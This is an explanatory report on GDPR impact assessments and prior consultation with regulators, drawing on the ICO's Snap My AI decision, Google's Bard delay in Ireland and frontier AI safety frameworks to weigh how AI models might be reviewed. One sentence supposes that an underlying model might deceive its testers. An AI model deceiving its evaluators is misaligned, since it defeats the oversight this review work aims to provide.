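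Small releases often reveal common problems but are poor at ruling out rare ones. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for a month and nobody causes a serious incident. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million users would cause about 30,000 incidents a month. The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the first ones, but vetted early customers are unlikely to resemble criminals who gain access later.

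### What the answers are worth

The main benefit of such a test is that it makes the provider record the alternatives it rejected. The regional council lost in Marseille because it could not show why badges would not be enough. A regulator could likewise challenge a provider that had never considered limiting access to vetted users, or review its recorded reasons after an accident. Regulators already examine such reasoning for AI products. The ICO, for example, criticised Snap's necessity analysis for its chatbot.

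The necessity test can also catch risks that scoring alone would let through. A provider might rate the risk of releasing a model's weights as medium and go ahead under its own rules. Under the necessity test, the provider would have to explain why it should take even a medium risk if a hosted service would satisfy nearly all of its customers.

But an organisation can word its purpose so that only the option it already prefers would achieve it. A school that wants facial recognition can say that it aims to catch borrowed badges, and a provider can say that it aims to give the widest possible access to advanced AI. The EDPB's explainer calls for "specific and explicit reasons", which helps with vague purposes but not with specific ones worded in this way.

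The benefits of a frontier model are also far more speculative than hours saved on attendance registers. A provider could point to diseases that its model might help to cure, and a large enough imagined benefit will outweigh almost any risk. The regulator would seldom have a better estimate of the benefit. Under the EDPB's explainer, an organisation may count benefits to itself as well as to the people affected and to society. The provider of a frontier model could therefore count its own revenue as a benefit alongside the cures, while strangers bore much of the risk.

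### How current frameworks treat benefits and rivals

The Code of Practice leaves benefits out of the decision to release a model. Providers that sign it define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable with a safety margin added. They don't have to show that anybody needs the model, and they can't use its benefits to justify an unacceptable risk.

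The Code uses the words "necessary" and "proportionate" differently from a DPIA. Its glossary defines "appropriate" measures as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing risk. Its proportionality principle matches the amount of scrutiny to the size of the risk, which spares providers needless work. In a DPIA, proportionality protects the people whose data the organisation uses.

The Code lets providers skip some work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but only if they have detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its weights. A rival's closed model will therefore rarely qualify. The exemption from the security commitment is more generous, covering any model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public. This is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it, but it means that one company's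 open release can reduce the security required of other companies.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for EU and Californian law and has a separate document for its own policy. The framework bases decisions to accept risk on risk levels, safeguards and safety margins, and its section on accepting risk does not mention benefits or competitors. One of its risk levels for biological and chemical threats depends on how much the model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so newer releases by rivals don't make that help look smaller.

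OpenAI's own policy is more flexible. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

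Anthropic has moved from a fixed limit towards a balancing approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under the 2026 policy, whether the company holds to that commitment can depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

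In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that explain whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk. The reports are the closest any of these frameworks comes to the GDPR's proportionality test, though Anthropic weighs the benefits and risks itself.

Arguments from marginal risk can go wrong even when every company is honest. Suppose five companies have models that could help with the same kind of attack. If one releases its model with weak safeguards, each of the others can truthfully say that doing the same would add little risk. But if all four follow, attackers have five models to choose from, and fixing any one of them barely reduces the risk. OpenAI's check on overall risk could prevent this if the company counts the combined effect. Under the GDPR's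 necessity test, a school can't justify its cameras on the grounds that a neighbouring school already has them.

Anthropic's worry about unilateral pauses is a separate argument. It may well be right, but any company can make the same argument about itself, and a regulator can't check it from one company's documents. A law that bound all frontier developers would remove much of the problem. Anthropic suggests that third parties should decide which developers need to make a case for safety, and whether that case is adequate.

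Such a law could weigh benefits without letting them justify every risk. According to the EDPS, an EU measure that limits privacy must have a clear basis in law and must not destroy the essence of the right. A measure that fails either requirement is unlawful whatever its benefits, and necessity and proportionality are assessed only if it meets both. For frontier models, the equivalent of protecting the essence of the right would be a fixed limit on risk. The questions about capabilities, weights and scale would then apply to any model within that limit. A provider could cite a possible cure to explain why researchers need a capability, but not to justify exceeding the limit.

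## When must a regulator be consulted first, and how often does it happen?

The fictional hospital decided to consult its supervisory authority about the triage chatbot because, even with every planned safeguard, a missed emergency could kill a patient. Article 36 of the GDPR governs this consultation. Few real organisations reach this stage, and the reasons matter for any AI law that would send only the riskiest models to a regulator.

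### What the hospital sends, and how long it waits

The hospital sends the authority its DPIA and the contact details of its data protection officer. It also explains the purposes and means of the processing, the planned safeguards, and how it divides responsibilities with the supplier that runs the language model. The authority can ask for anything else it needs.

The authority then has up to eight weeks to respond, and can take six more if the plan is complex. It must announce an extension and its reasons within a month. If the hospital applied on 1 March, the authority would have until 26 April, or until 7 June with the extension. The authority can also pause these periods while it waits for information, so the hospital may wait longer.

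The GDPR requires the authority to give written advice only if it thinks the plan would break the regulation, particularly if the controller has overlooked risks or done too little about them. Controllers therefore don't receive certificates of approval through this procedure. The authority can also use its ordinary powers, which include ordering changes and restricting or banning the processing.

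Silence from the authority does not count as approval. According to the GDPR's preamble, an authority that misses the deadline keeps all its powers, including the power to prohibit the processing. Article 36 requires the hospital to consult before the processing starts, but it creates no explicit standstill, a period in which an activity may not start because a regulator is still reviewing it. Launching the chatbot in the third week would still defeat the purpose of consulting, and a hospital that had heard nothing and launched in the fifteenth week would do so at its own risk.

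This is tolerable for a chatbot, because the hospital can switch it off the day the regulator bans it. But a ban in week sixteen would achieve very little if thousands of people had already downloaded a model's weights.

When organisations share responsibility for processing, one of them can't consult the regulator for the rest. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises banks jointly with national authorities, asked in 2025 whether one body could consult for all of them. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a consultation by a national authority does not replace the ECB's own.

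Under Article 36(5), a member state can go further and require controllers to obtain the authority's permission before they process data for a task in the public interest, including social protection and public health. *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), describes a rule of this kind in Malta, where researchers need permission to use genetic, biometric, health or social care data. The authority shares the work with the University of Malta's ethics committee, which first assesses each proposal, but the authority makes the decision and can refuse permission.

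### "In the absence of measures"

A controller must consult the regulator when its DPIA shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. Read literally, this refers to the risk before safeguards. On that reading, nearly every required DPIA would go to the regulator, because a controller needs a DPIA only if its plans are likely to be high-risk.

Regulators read the phrase as referring to residual risk instead. The GDPR's preamble supports this reading and adds a second condition, that the controller believes it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. The Article 29 Working Party took the same view in its guidelines. Poland's authority goes furthest, describing consultation as suited to an "exceptional situation" in which the controller can find no good solution.

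Two of the hospital's four risks reached its own threshold of 9 before the extra safeguards, and both scored below 9 afterwards. By that threshold, either risk would require consultation on the literal reading, but neither would on the residual reading.

The residual reading is probably the only workable one, since the literal reading would send the authorities more files than they could handle. But it means the controller chooses the safeguards, estimates how well they will work, and so decides whether a regulator sees the plan.

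### The notification duty that Europe gave up

The 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR generally required controllers to notify the data protection authority before they began automated processing, although member states could grant exemptions. The authorities kept public registers of these notifications.

The GDPR abolished this notification duty. According to Recital 89, part of the preamble, the duty created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". The legislators called such duties "indiscriminate" and wanted procedures that focus on high-risk processing instead.

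A duty to notify regulators of everything leaves them little time to read what they receive. If 100,000 organisations each filed one form and an official spent an hour on each, the work would occupy about 60 people for a year. Slovakia's entire authority had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff in 2023, according to its reply to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023), a questionnaire for national authorities. An hour is also too little to find a hidden danger in anything complicated.

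Some officials told FRA, however, that having to authorise research under the old system had kept their authorities informed about risky projects, and that they lost this source of information when the GDPR took effect.

The failure of general notification is a weak argument against reviewing every frontier model. The directive covered a vast number of ordinary activities, from payrolls to customer lists, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A regulator could open a file on each model, but would have difficulty understanding what the files contained.

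### How many organisations consult

No official count covers the whole of Europe. The best comparison is *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020), which reports figures that EU authorities gave to GDPR.pl, a Polish data protection website. It covers only the authorities that replied, from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to about October 2020. It also includes the number of fines in some countries. The table adds rates per million inhabitants because the countries differ so much in size.

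| Country | Requests | Requests per million people | Fines | Fines per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 16 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 | not given | – |
| Sweden | 30 | 3 | not given | – |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Latvia | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 | 26 | 0.3 |
| Poland | none valid | 0 | 9 | 0.2 |

Even Finland's 90 requests amount to only about three a month. Germany's single request looks implausibly low and may reflect missing replies, because the country divides supervision among many state authorities. But that explanation doesn't apply to Britain, and Finnish organisations consulted about a hundred times as often per head as British ones. Finland is very unlikely to have had a hundred times as much dangerous processing per head, so organisations and regulators in the two countries must have understood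 or applied the same article very differently.

These figures are now six years old, and newer ones are hard to find. In 2023 the European Commission asked national authorities about complaints, investigations, fines, budgets and staff, but not about prior consultation, the main procedure for involving a regulator before something goes wrong.

FRA's study fills part of the gap, though without numbers. Between June 2022 and June 2023, its researchers held 70 interviews with staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 member states. At each authority, they usually interviewed the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and one responsible for complaints, investigations or sanctions. FRA reports that authorities receive "very few requests for prior consultation" and see few DPIAs either. The interviews were confidential and FRA did not check the statements, so the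 findings are best read as regulators' beliefs about their own work. Regulators have an interest in describing themselves as short of money, but less reason to understate how often companies consult them.

EU institutions follow a parallel regulation. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) gives the small number of prior consultations as one reason the EDPS surveyed the institutions about their DPIAs again.

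Europol, the EU's police agency, consults far more often. In 2025 the EDPS issued eight opinions in response to its requests, and another request was withdrawn. The subjects included machine-learning models for sorting data from seized devices, and fingerprint searches of the EU's visa database. Europol also began a consultation on a tool to find and blur children's faces in images, but paused it because of unresolved legal questions about training the model. It planned to return with an updated assessment.

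Eurojust, which helps national prosecutors work together, consulted the EDPS for the fifth time about a single database of war crimes evidence when it wanted to add software that reads text in scanned documents and to share the data in new ways. Earlier consultations had covered matters such as storage and automated translation. Repeated consultation of this kind is close to what a regulator of frontier models would want, since providers also keep adding tools and new kinds of access to systems they have already assessed.

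Part of the difference lies in the law. For police and judicial data, EU bodies must consult when their assessment indicates a high risk in the absence of measures, and also when the type of processing itself involves a high risk, particularly because of new technology. The second ground doesn't mention safeguards. Europol's data are also unusually sensitive and the EDPS watches the agency closely, so the comparison doesn't prove that the broader trigger causes the extra consultations. It does show that one organisation can consult several times a year without the system breaking down.

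### Why so few?

The most favourable explanation for the low number of consultations is that DPIAs work. If organisations find their high risks and reduce them, they have nothing left to consult the regulator about. This must be true of many projects, such as when a school drops facial recognition and goes back to badges.

Good safeguards don't explain the low number of consultations well. If they were the reason, authorities would expect to see many DPIAs and few consultations, but the officials FRA interviewed complained of too few of both. Good safeguards also wouldn't explain the gap between Finland and the UK. And a controller that writes "high" in its DPIA, as Snap did for its chatbot, still has to recognise that this may require it to consult.

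Fear of the regulator may also discourage consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki report from their own practice that Polish managers avoid contacting the authority because they worry that doing so could disrupt their business. They also note that Finland had many requests and few fines, while Germany had the reverse, but warn that the data are too limited to show cause and effect.

Even that pattern disappears after adjusting for population. Finland imposed about three times as many fines per head as Germany. Iceland had the most fines per head in the table and the second-highest rate of requests, while the UK had very few of either. Fines therefore don't explain the differences between countries, although fear of them may still deter individual managers.

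Some of that fear is about losing the project rather than being fined. One official told FRA of a public body that developed a system without contacting the authority because it was afraid of a "no". In some member states, authorities cannot fine public bodies at all, so fines cannot be what those bodies fear.

Osiej and Czarnecki consider such caution mistaken, because they believe the authority's opinion is binding and in practice protects the controller from later trouble. But the GDPR calls the response only "advice", and gives no immunity to a controller that receives no reply. A manager who consults gives a detailed account of a risky plan to the body that can ban it, and may get little in return. Officials told FRA that they often keep their advice general, because they might later have to investigate a system they had helped to design.

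Poor understanding is the explanation with the most direct support. Interviewees told FRA that many controllers don't understand what the risks are or how to look for them, and that this was especially striking among controllers developing AI systems. Poland's authority received its first request in October 2018 and gave no advice, because the request lacked required information and had a faulty power of attorney. A few later letters were titled "request for prior consultation", but their senders only asked for a view on a particular legal question.

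Many organisations never get as far as applying Article 36 because they haven't completed a DPIA. Petitjean's *Few EU bodies have finalised a data protection impact assessment* reported on an early EDPS survey, answered by 40 data protection officers, which found that most of the EU bodies had not finished a single one. The later EDPS survey found progress, but still found weaknesses in the depth of the risk analysis. An organisation with a shallow analysis is likely to miss a high residual risk and sincerely conclude that it does not need to consult the regulator.

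### A trigger in the controller's hands

The controller's own finding decides whether it must consult the regulator, so fear and ignorance both lead to missed consultations. A frightened manager can deliberately score the risk too low, and an ignorant one will do so by accident.

The hospital's incentives all favour a lower score. If it gives the risk of bad advice a 9, it faces a wait of up to fourteen weeks, questions about its supplier and perhaps a ban, whereas with an 8 it can launch right away. Two honest assessors could easily disagree by one point, so the hospital can reach the lower score without lying, by resolving its doubts in its own favour under pressure from people who want the chatbot running.

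An organisation can be fined for failing to consult, but this depends on somebody reading the DPIA later, and the authority normally sees it only if it asks. According to FRA, complaints take up so much time that many authorities struggle to open investigations on their own initiative, which are the most likely way to discover a risk that nobody outside the organisation knows about.

The evidence that controllers understate their risk scores is indirect. A direct test would have independent assessors rescore a random sample of DPIAs that recorded a medium or low residual risk, without seeing the original results, and count how many should have gone to the regulator. FRA's interviews can't provide that count, because the officials had mostly never seen these DPIAs. The low number of consultations is what we would expect when controllers decide for themselves whether they must consult, but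 it doesn't show how much risk is going unreported.

### Could the authorities handle more?

If controllers began to consult as often as they should, many authorities would struggle to keep up. Interviewees in FRA's study acknowledged that budgets had grown since 2018, but most said the work had grown faster. According to EDPB data cited by FRA, 20 authorities considered their funding insufficient in 2023 and 23 considered themselves understaffed. Interviewees in only six member states thought their authority had enough staff. A 2021 audit by Lithuania's justice ministry concluded that the country's authority would have to double its workforce to do everything the GDPR required.

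Slovakia's figures support the general complaint. Its authority told the European Commission that it lost about an eighth of its staff between 2020 and 2023. The number of complaints it received rose by about a third over the same period, even though it reported its figures in October 2023, before the year ended.

Data protection authorities usually put complaints first because the GDPR obliges them to deal with every one. Officials told FRA that this pushes aside advice and prevention. AI is now adding to this workload. The EDPS received 2,725 complaints in 2025 that fell outside its powers, nearly five times as many as in 2024, and it links the increase to automated and AI tools that send people to the wrong authority.

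Money alone wouldn't solve the shortage of technical expertise. Interviewees in almost ten member states told FRA that they had too few information technology specialists, and one authority had two. At least eight authorities said they had trained specialists and then lost them to better-paying private companies. Most had handled almost no cases involving new technologies, and most felt unprepared for them. One authority answered nearly every question about new technology by referring people to the EDPB's guidelines.

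Regulators learn from working with real systems. An official whose authority ran a "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision, said the staff had sat with data scientists and learned things about a machine-learning method that they would never otherwise have known. Consultations could give authorities similar practice, but they are rare. An authority that sees one difficult case every few years has little chance to become good at judging such cases, and controllers then have less reason to consult it.

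### Review on the provider's own finding

If a frontier AI law copied Article 36, it would require providers to consult a regulator whenever their own assessment found that a severe risk remained high. A provider that reached that conclusion would probably add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then record a lower risk. A provider that considered the risk acceptable would have no duty to consult. The regulator might receive no requests for years, and would have difficulty telling whether this was because the models were safe or because the assessments were bad.

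The worst gap arises when a provider honestly underestimates a risk. Suppose providers assess 20 models in a year, and two of them could help someone start an epidemic. Tests reveal the danger in one, so its provider consults the regulator, but they miss it in the other, so its provider records a low risk and releases the model. The regulator never hears about the second model, although it most needs outside review. Fining providers for failing to consult would not help, because this provider followed the rule. Emergent harms would always fall into this gap.

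A law could use facts that others can check to decide which models need an outside review, as the rule for Europol partly does with new technology, instead of relying on the provider's opinion of its own safeguards. The case for relying on the provider is that it knows its model best, that a fourteen-week review hurts a company whose rivals are releasing models, and that a duty covering every small update would repeat the mistake of the 1995 directive. These are good reasons to limit the number and length of reviews, but they don't justify letting the provider's opinion decide which models get one.

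A regulator that received every file would still depend on what the provider put in it. One official told FRA about ministries that ask for an opinion on draft laws and present the facts that favour their preferred solution. "They don't tell you the downside, either deliberately or not," the official said, adding that some aren't aware of it.

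## What happens when a regulator examines the DPIA of an AI product?

In 2023 the ICO obtained five versions of the DPIA for My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reviews each part of the fifth version and explains what was wrong with the earlier four. Authorities see few DPIAs, so the case is a rare record of what a regulator does and doesn't examine in one.

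### The launch of My AI

Snap, the American company behind Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It chose an OpenAI language model and dated its first DPIA 24 February. Three days later it launched a chatbot, My AI, for paying Snapchat+ subscribers. A second version of the DPIA followed on 13 April, and on 19 April Snap opened My AI to all its UK users. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

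Snap sometimes releases a feature to subscribers first to see how its keenest users receive it. A staged release like this can limit harm, but only if the first users are no more vulnerable than the rest. Many of My AI's early users were children aged 13 to 17, who made up about 35% of its daily users in the UK between 1 March and 18 April. In April, the month of the full launch, about 13% of monthly users were in that age group.

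Snap had approached the ICO in March and put My AI on the draft agenda for a meeting, which took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO later asked informally for the DPIA, Snap answered that it was a "live document" and that it preferred to respond to questions from an ICO blog post. A company could withhold a DPIA indefinitely on the grounds that it is still changing.

On 19 May the ICO used its legal powers to demand every version of the DPIA. Snap sent the fourth a week later, then the first three with parts blacked out, and finally complete copies on 5 June. By then the chatbot had been available to all UK users for nearly seven weeks.

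The ICO opened an investigation in June and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. It proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until Snap had carried out a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that it complied with the law. This requirement would have worked much like a licence, but it never took effect. Snap submitted its fifth DPIA on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing in December. The ICO closed the case on 21 May 2024 without ordering Snap to do anything.

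### Four provisional faults

In its preliminary notice, the ICO found a fault in each of the four parts that Article 35(7) requires. It did not make these findings final against the earlier versions, because its decision concerned whether the fifth version complied.

| Required part | What the ICO provisionally found missing | What the fifth version added |
|---|---|---|
| Description | How Snap used conversations for advertising, how long it kept data, how much sensitive data it handled, and public concerns about generative AI | The path of a message through Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft (which supplied the adverts), with retention periods and user numbers |
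| Necessity and proportionality | How a generative chatbot differs from a search tool, and whether people would tell it more | A comparison of the two, which concluded that people would probably be more careful with My AI |
| Risks | Advertising to teenagers, sensitive data on a large scale, and users' poor understanding of the technology | Seven general risks with reasons for each score, and a separate analysis for teenagers |
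| Safeguards | Measures specific to teenagers, an accurate account of a warning to users, and an explanation of Snap's privacy policies | Age-appropriate answers, parental oversight, the restored warning, and specific limits on access to data |

The earlier risk assessments were tables of one-word entries, such as "probable" and "significant", and gave no reasons. The fifth version explained its scores. For example, it rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content, including adverts, as high before safeguards and medium after them. It also listed safeguards that Snap had considered and rejected, so a regulator can challenge those decisions.

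The most concrete fault concerned the warning to users. The first three versions listed a notice telling new users not to share confidential or sensitive information as a safeguard. Snap moved this instruction to a support page in May 2023 without giving a reason, despite evidence that people were sharing sensitive information with the chatbot. It put the instruction back in the notice in December. A regulator that read only the DPIA would have credited Snap with a safeguard that most users never saw. Reviewers of a frontier model face the same problem if they read about its filters without checking which ones are running.

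The ICO was much less demanding about whether Snap's conclusions were correct. Snap claimed that people would share sensitive information more cautiously with My AI than with a traditional search service. The ICO said it had not determined whether this was reasonable, but accepted the passage as evidence that Snap had considered the question. It also took no position on Snap's legal grounds for using the data, or on whether Snap kept conversations for too long.

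Yet the ICO had evidence relevant to the claim about caution. It cites Snap's own log of problems with My AI's answers when it says that the chatbot handled data about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. The log can't show whether people were more open with My AI than with a search box, but a comparison with Snapchat's own search function might have shown this.

### The risk marked "accepted"

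In its first four DPIAs, Snap wrote that My AI's risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. In all four, it rated harm to this group as probable and significant, and the overall risk as high. It also rated the residual risk as "high" and marked it as "accepted". Snap had nevertheless launched My AI without consulting the ICO, so the ICO provisionally found a second breach, of Article 36.

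Snap replied that the entry was a mistake. In a witness statement formally declared to be true, a senior executive said that Snap had decided, at meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023, that its safeguards reduced the risk to teenagers to medium. The executive said that someone then recorded the wrong level in the first DPIA, and that the error passed into the next three versions "without anyone in the team noticing".

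The ICO observed that Snap had been somewhat inconsistent about the details. It also noted that Snap called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous" even though such an important error had appeared four times. It still accepted Snap's explanation and found no breach of Article 36.

The explanation is believable, because teams often copy an old document to make a new one, and a wrong entry in a table is easy to miss. But the ICO had also provisionally found that the first two versions contained no safeguards specific to teenagers. Snap may have relied on general safeguards, or on measures it had recorded elsewhere, but a reader of the DPIA had no reason to believe that the risk had fallen to medium.

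Even on Snap's account, the DPIA failed as a check on the launch. Four versions of the DPIA for a product popular with children recorded a high remaining risk to children, and nobody at the company asked why. The people responsible either missed an error because they weren't reading the document closely, or read a correct entry and launched the product anyway.

Article 36 applies when a DPIA "indicates" a high risk, and these four did. The ICO relied instead on a Snap executive's account, given months later, of what the company had believed. It is fair to forgive an honest clerical error, but a company that had accepted a high risk would also have an incentive to call it a clerical error. For a frontier model, it would be safer to treat a written finding of high risk as binding unless the provider corrects it, with reasons, before release.

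*ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs* (Boardman) suggests an automated process that sends any DPIA with a high residual risk for checking. This would catch clerical errors, and it would also catch real high risks if the checker is free to delay the launch.

### How much did the review achieve?

Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Snapchat case a blueprint for regulator engagement on AI*, argues that constructive engagement with the ICO can strengthen people's protection and let a company launch new technology without sanctions. He adds that the decision isn't an unequivocal "all clear" for My AI. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) calls the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and says it made Snap review the risks more thoroughly.

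The fifth DPIA was clearly better than the fourth, and the ICO's pressure is the most likely reason. Snap wrote four versions in about three months without fixing the main faults. The fifth arrived 47 days after the ICO threatened to halt the chatbot in the UK. The threat probably mattered more than the earlier conversations.

The effect on the product is harder to establish. Snap restored the warning and told the ICO in February 2024 that parents could now switch off My AI on a teenager's account. These changes are real but small. Other safeguards in the fifth DPIA may have already existed before Snap added them to the document. For instance, according to the fifth version, Snap gives OpenAI's model a user's age group so that it can answer suitably, but Snap had described a similar arrangement to the ICO in July, before the preliminary notice. In its decision, the ICO didn't examine whether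 the new safeguards worked or whether teenagers were any safer.

The review didn't affect when My AI launched. The product had been available for almost nine months before it had a DPIA that the ICO accepted, and for nearly fifteen months by the time of the decision. On the strictest reading, the review mostly improved the paperwork for a product already in use, and the central dispute ended when the ICO took the company's word.

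A regulator that rewards depth of analysis also risks rewarding length. Boardman heads one part of her article "Longer is better" and describes the new risk assessments as "padding out the analysis". She also suggests that large language models could make detailed DPIAs better and cheaper to write. That would help companies that have done the thinking. But companies could also use the models to produce pages of plausible reasons without doing it, so detail is weaker evidence of effort than it was when people had to write it themselves.

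### When a court judges the conclusion

The ICO's decision cites a test from *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019), a case about police cameras that scan faces in public and compare them with a watchlist. The High Court said a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". A DPIA fails if the controller started from a demonstrably false premise, or if its approach was "clearly lacking". A controller can meet this modest standard and still be wrong.

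The High Court accepted the force's DPIA, but the Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2020. The police had written the DPIA on the basis that their cameras did not infringe the right to private life. The appeal judges held that the cameras did, because the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Because the DPIA was wrong on this point, it had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to deal with them.

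The appeal court decided for itself whether the assumption behind the assessment was correct, which the ICO had avoided doing with Snap's claim about cautious users. Judges are well placed to do this when the assumption is about the law, but they would find it much harder to evaluate a provider's claim that its model could not help someone make a biological weapon.

The judgment meant that the police needed tighter rules before they could lawfully use the cameras in the same way again. It did not require different software, and it came too late to affect the cameras' earlier use.

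### What Snap could know about OpenAI's model

The ICO concluded that Snap alone was the controller for My AI. OpenAI was a processor, and Snap used OpenAI's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. Snap therefore had to assess a product whose most important component it had not made.

The fifth DPIA describes how Snap handled messages to and from the model. With each message, Snap sent OpenAI some earlier messages, the user's age group and rough location, and rules for how to answer. Snap checked the reply against a list of terms and showed an error message if any appeared. For some sensitive questions, it gave vetted information instead of a normal answer.

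In its published decision, the ICO doesn't discuss how OpenAI trained the model, which dangers OpenAI tested for, or which failures it already knew about. On whether the technology was ready, the ICO reports the opinion of Snap, OpenAI's customer, which said it had waited for "ChatGPT 3.5" because it then saw a reasonable prospect of good results for users. Snap could test the model's answers, and it kept a daily log of problems from April to June 2023, but a customer can't inspect the training data or the model's internal workings through an API.

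This was enough to examine some of the risks that concerned the ICO. For example, Snap could find out for itself whether the chatbot gave a 14-year-old unsuitable advice. But it would be poorly placed to judge whether the underlying model could plan a cyberattack or deceive its testers. Thousands of other companies might build on the same model, and all of them could write DPIAs of their own products that met the ICO's standard without looking for such dangers.

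Regulators have also asked for assessments of the models themselves. In June 2023 the ICO (2023) asked Google for any DPIAs it had produced for its chatbot Bard or for PaLM 2, the language model underneath it. In September 2024 Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024), opened a formal inquiry into whether Google should have carried out a DPIA before using Europeans' personal data to develop PaLM 2. There was no sign of a decision by early December 2026. The inquiry began fourteen months after Google launched Bard in the EU, so it could not influence how Google built PaLM 2.

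### The delay of Bard

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads EU supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In late May 2023, Google told the DPC that Bard would launch in the EU by mid-June. Days before the planned launch, deputy commissioner Graham Doyle said that the DPC had not received a detailed briefing or seen a DPIA, according to Silicon Republic.

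According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the DPC reviewed Google's documents and was concerned about the extent of Google's assessments and about missing information. The DPC sent Google a detailed set of questions, and Google paused the EU launch of Bard. Google launched it there on 13 July, about a month late.

In the meantime, Google had added a more prominent warning, explanations inside the product, an updated privacy notice and educational material. Users could also opt out of having Google review their conversations, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023). Google promised the DPC a report after three months. The DPC later recommended further changes to the information for users and to how long Google kept their data.

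The review therefore changed when Bard launched and what notices and controls it had. Nothing in the DPC's account suggests that the review changed the model or the answers Bard gave. The DPC had not finished its assessment when Google launched Bard, and was still working through what it called "voluminous and evolving documentation" afterwards.

Even so, the DPC achieved something that the ICO did not in Snap's case, because it raised its concerns before Google launched its product. It did this without a formal ban, though Google presumably knew that the DPC could order one and impose heavy fines. The DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers of data to the United States in the same month that Google announced its plans. A regulator without such powers might have waited longer for answers to the same questions.

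The case also shows that a voluntary procedure can leave a regulator little time. Google gave about three weeks' notice of a product for hundreds of millions of people. If Google had launched it on schedule, the DPC would have had to decide within days whether to try to stop a service whose DPIA it had not seen.

### Early review in Ireland

Bard was part of a larger programme. The Data Protection Commission (2026) says it dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and that most of these engagements ended in recommendations. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Its aim is to influence a product's design before the company starts to process personal data.

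These figures contrast with the tiny number of formal consultations under Article 36. The Irish experience suggests that large companies will talk to a regulator before a launch if the conversation is informal and the regulator often starts it. The DPC initiated 57% of its 498 engagements with technology multinationals in 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Under a voluntary programme, however, the company that most needs a review may not contact the regulator.

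Many of the resulting changes concern what companies tell their users. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) says that 72% of the supervision decisions involved transparency. Arthur Cox gives the example of Etsy, an online marketplace. After the DPC raised concerns about its chatbot, Etsy added a link to its help centre and a reference to retention periods in its privacy policy. Better notices help people decide what to type into a chatbot, but they would do almost nothing to protect people from someone who uses the chatbot to harm them.

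The DPC has sometimes obtained changes to a product's design, not only new wording. In 2021 it told Meta that people might not notice when someone was filming them with its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The next version, which Meta announced in 2023, had a blinking recording light more than twice as large, and protection against tampering. The DPC's account doesn't mention a DPIA.

On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced the newest and most far-reaching result: several technology companies had dropped plans to train AI models on private messages. The companies had intended to use data that their AI agents extracted from services such as email. This would have affected both the people who connected an agent to their accounts and everyone who wrote to them, and most of those correspondents would not have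 known. The statement doesn't name the companies or say whether they had assessed this risk in a DPIA.

In this case the regulator changed the companies' plans for the data before they carried them out. It also had a firmer basis than a disputed risk score. It told the companies that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR at all, so they could not answer by rating the risk as medium. So far the DPC has a set of commitments from the companies, and it has promised to make sure they keep them. To do that, it will need to know what goes into their training data, which a company's own documents may not reliably show.

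## Do DPIAs change what organisations do?

Regulators never see most DPIAs, so any good they do has to happen inside the organisations that write them. How much good they do is unknown, because nobody has counted how often a DPIA made an organisation change its plans. Researchers have mostly asked privacy professionals about their work, and one regulator has read a few dozen finished DPIAs.

Writing a DPIA, writing a good one and changing the design are three separate outcomes. The fictional hospital could write a DPIA that covers only data security and overlooks the risk of bad medical advice. It could also write an excellent one that calls for nurses to check the chatbot's answers, then launch the chatbot without those checks.

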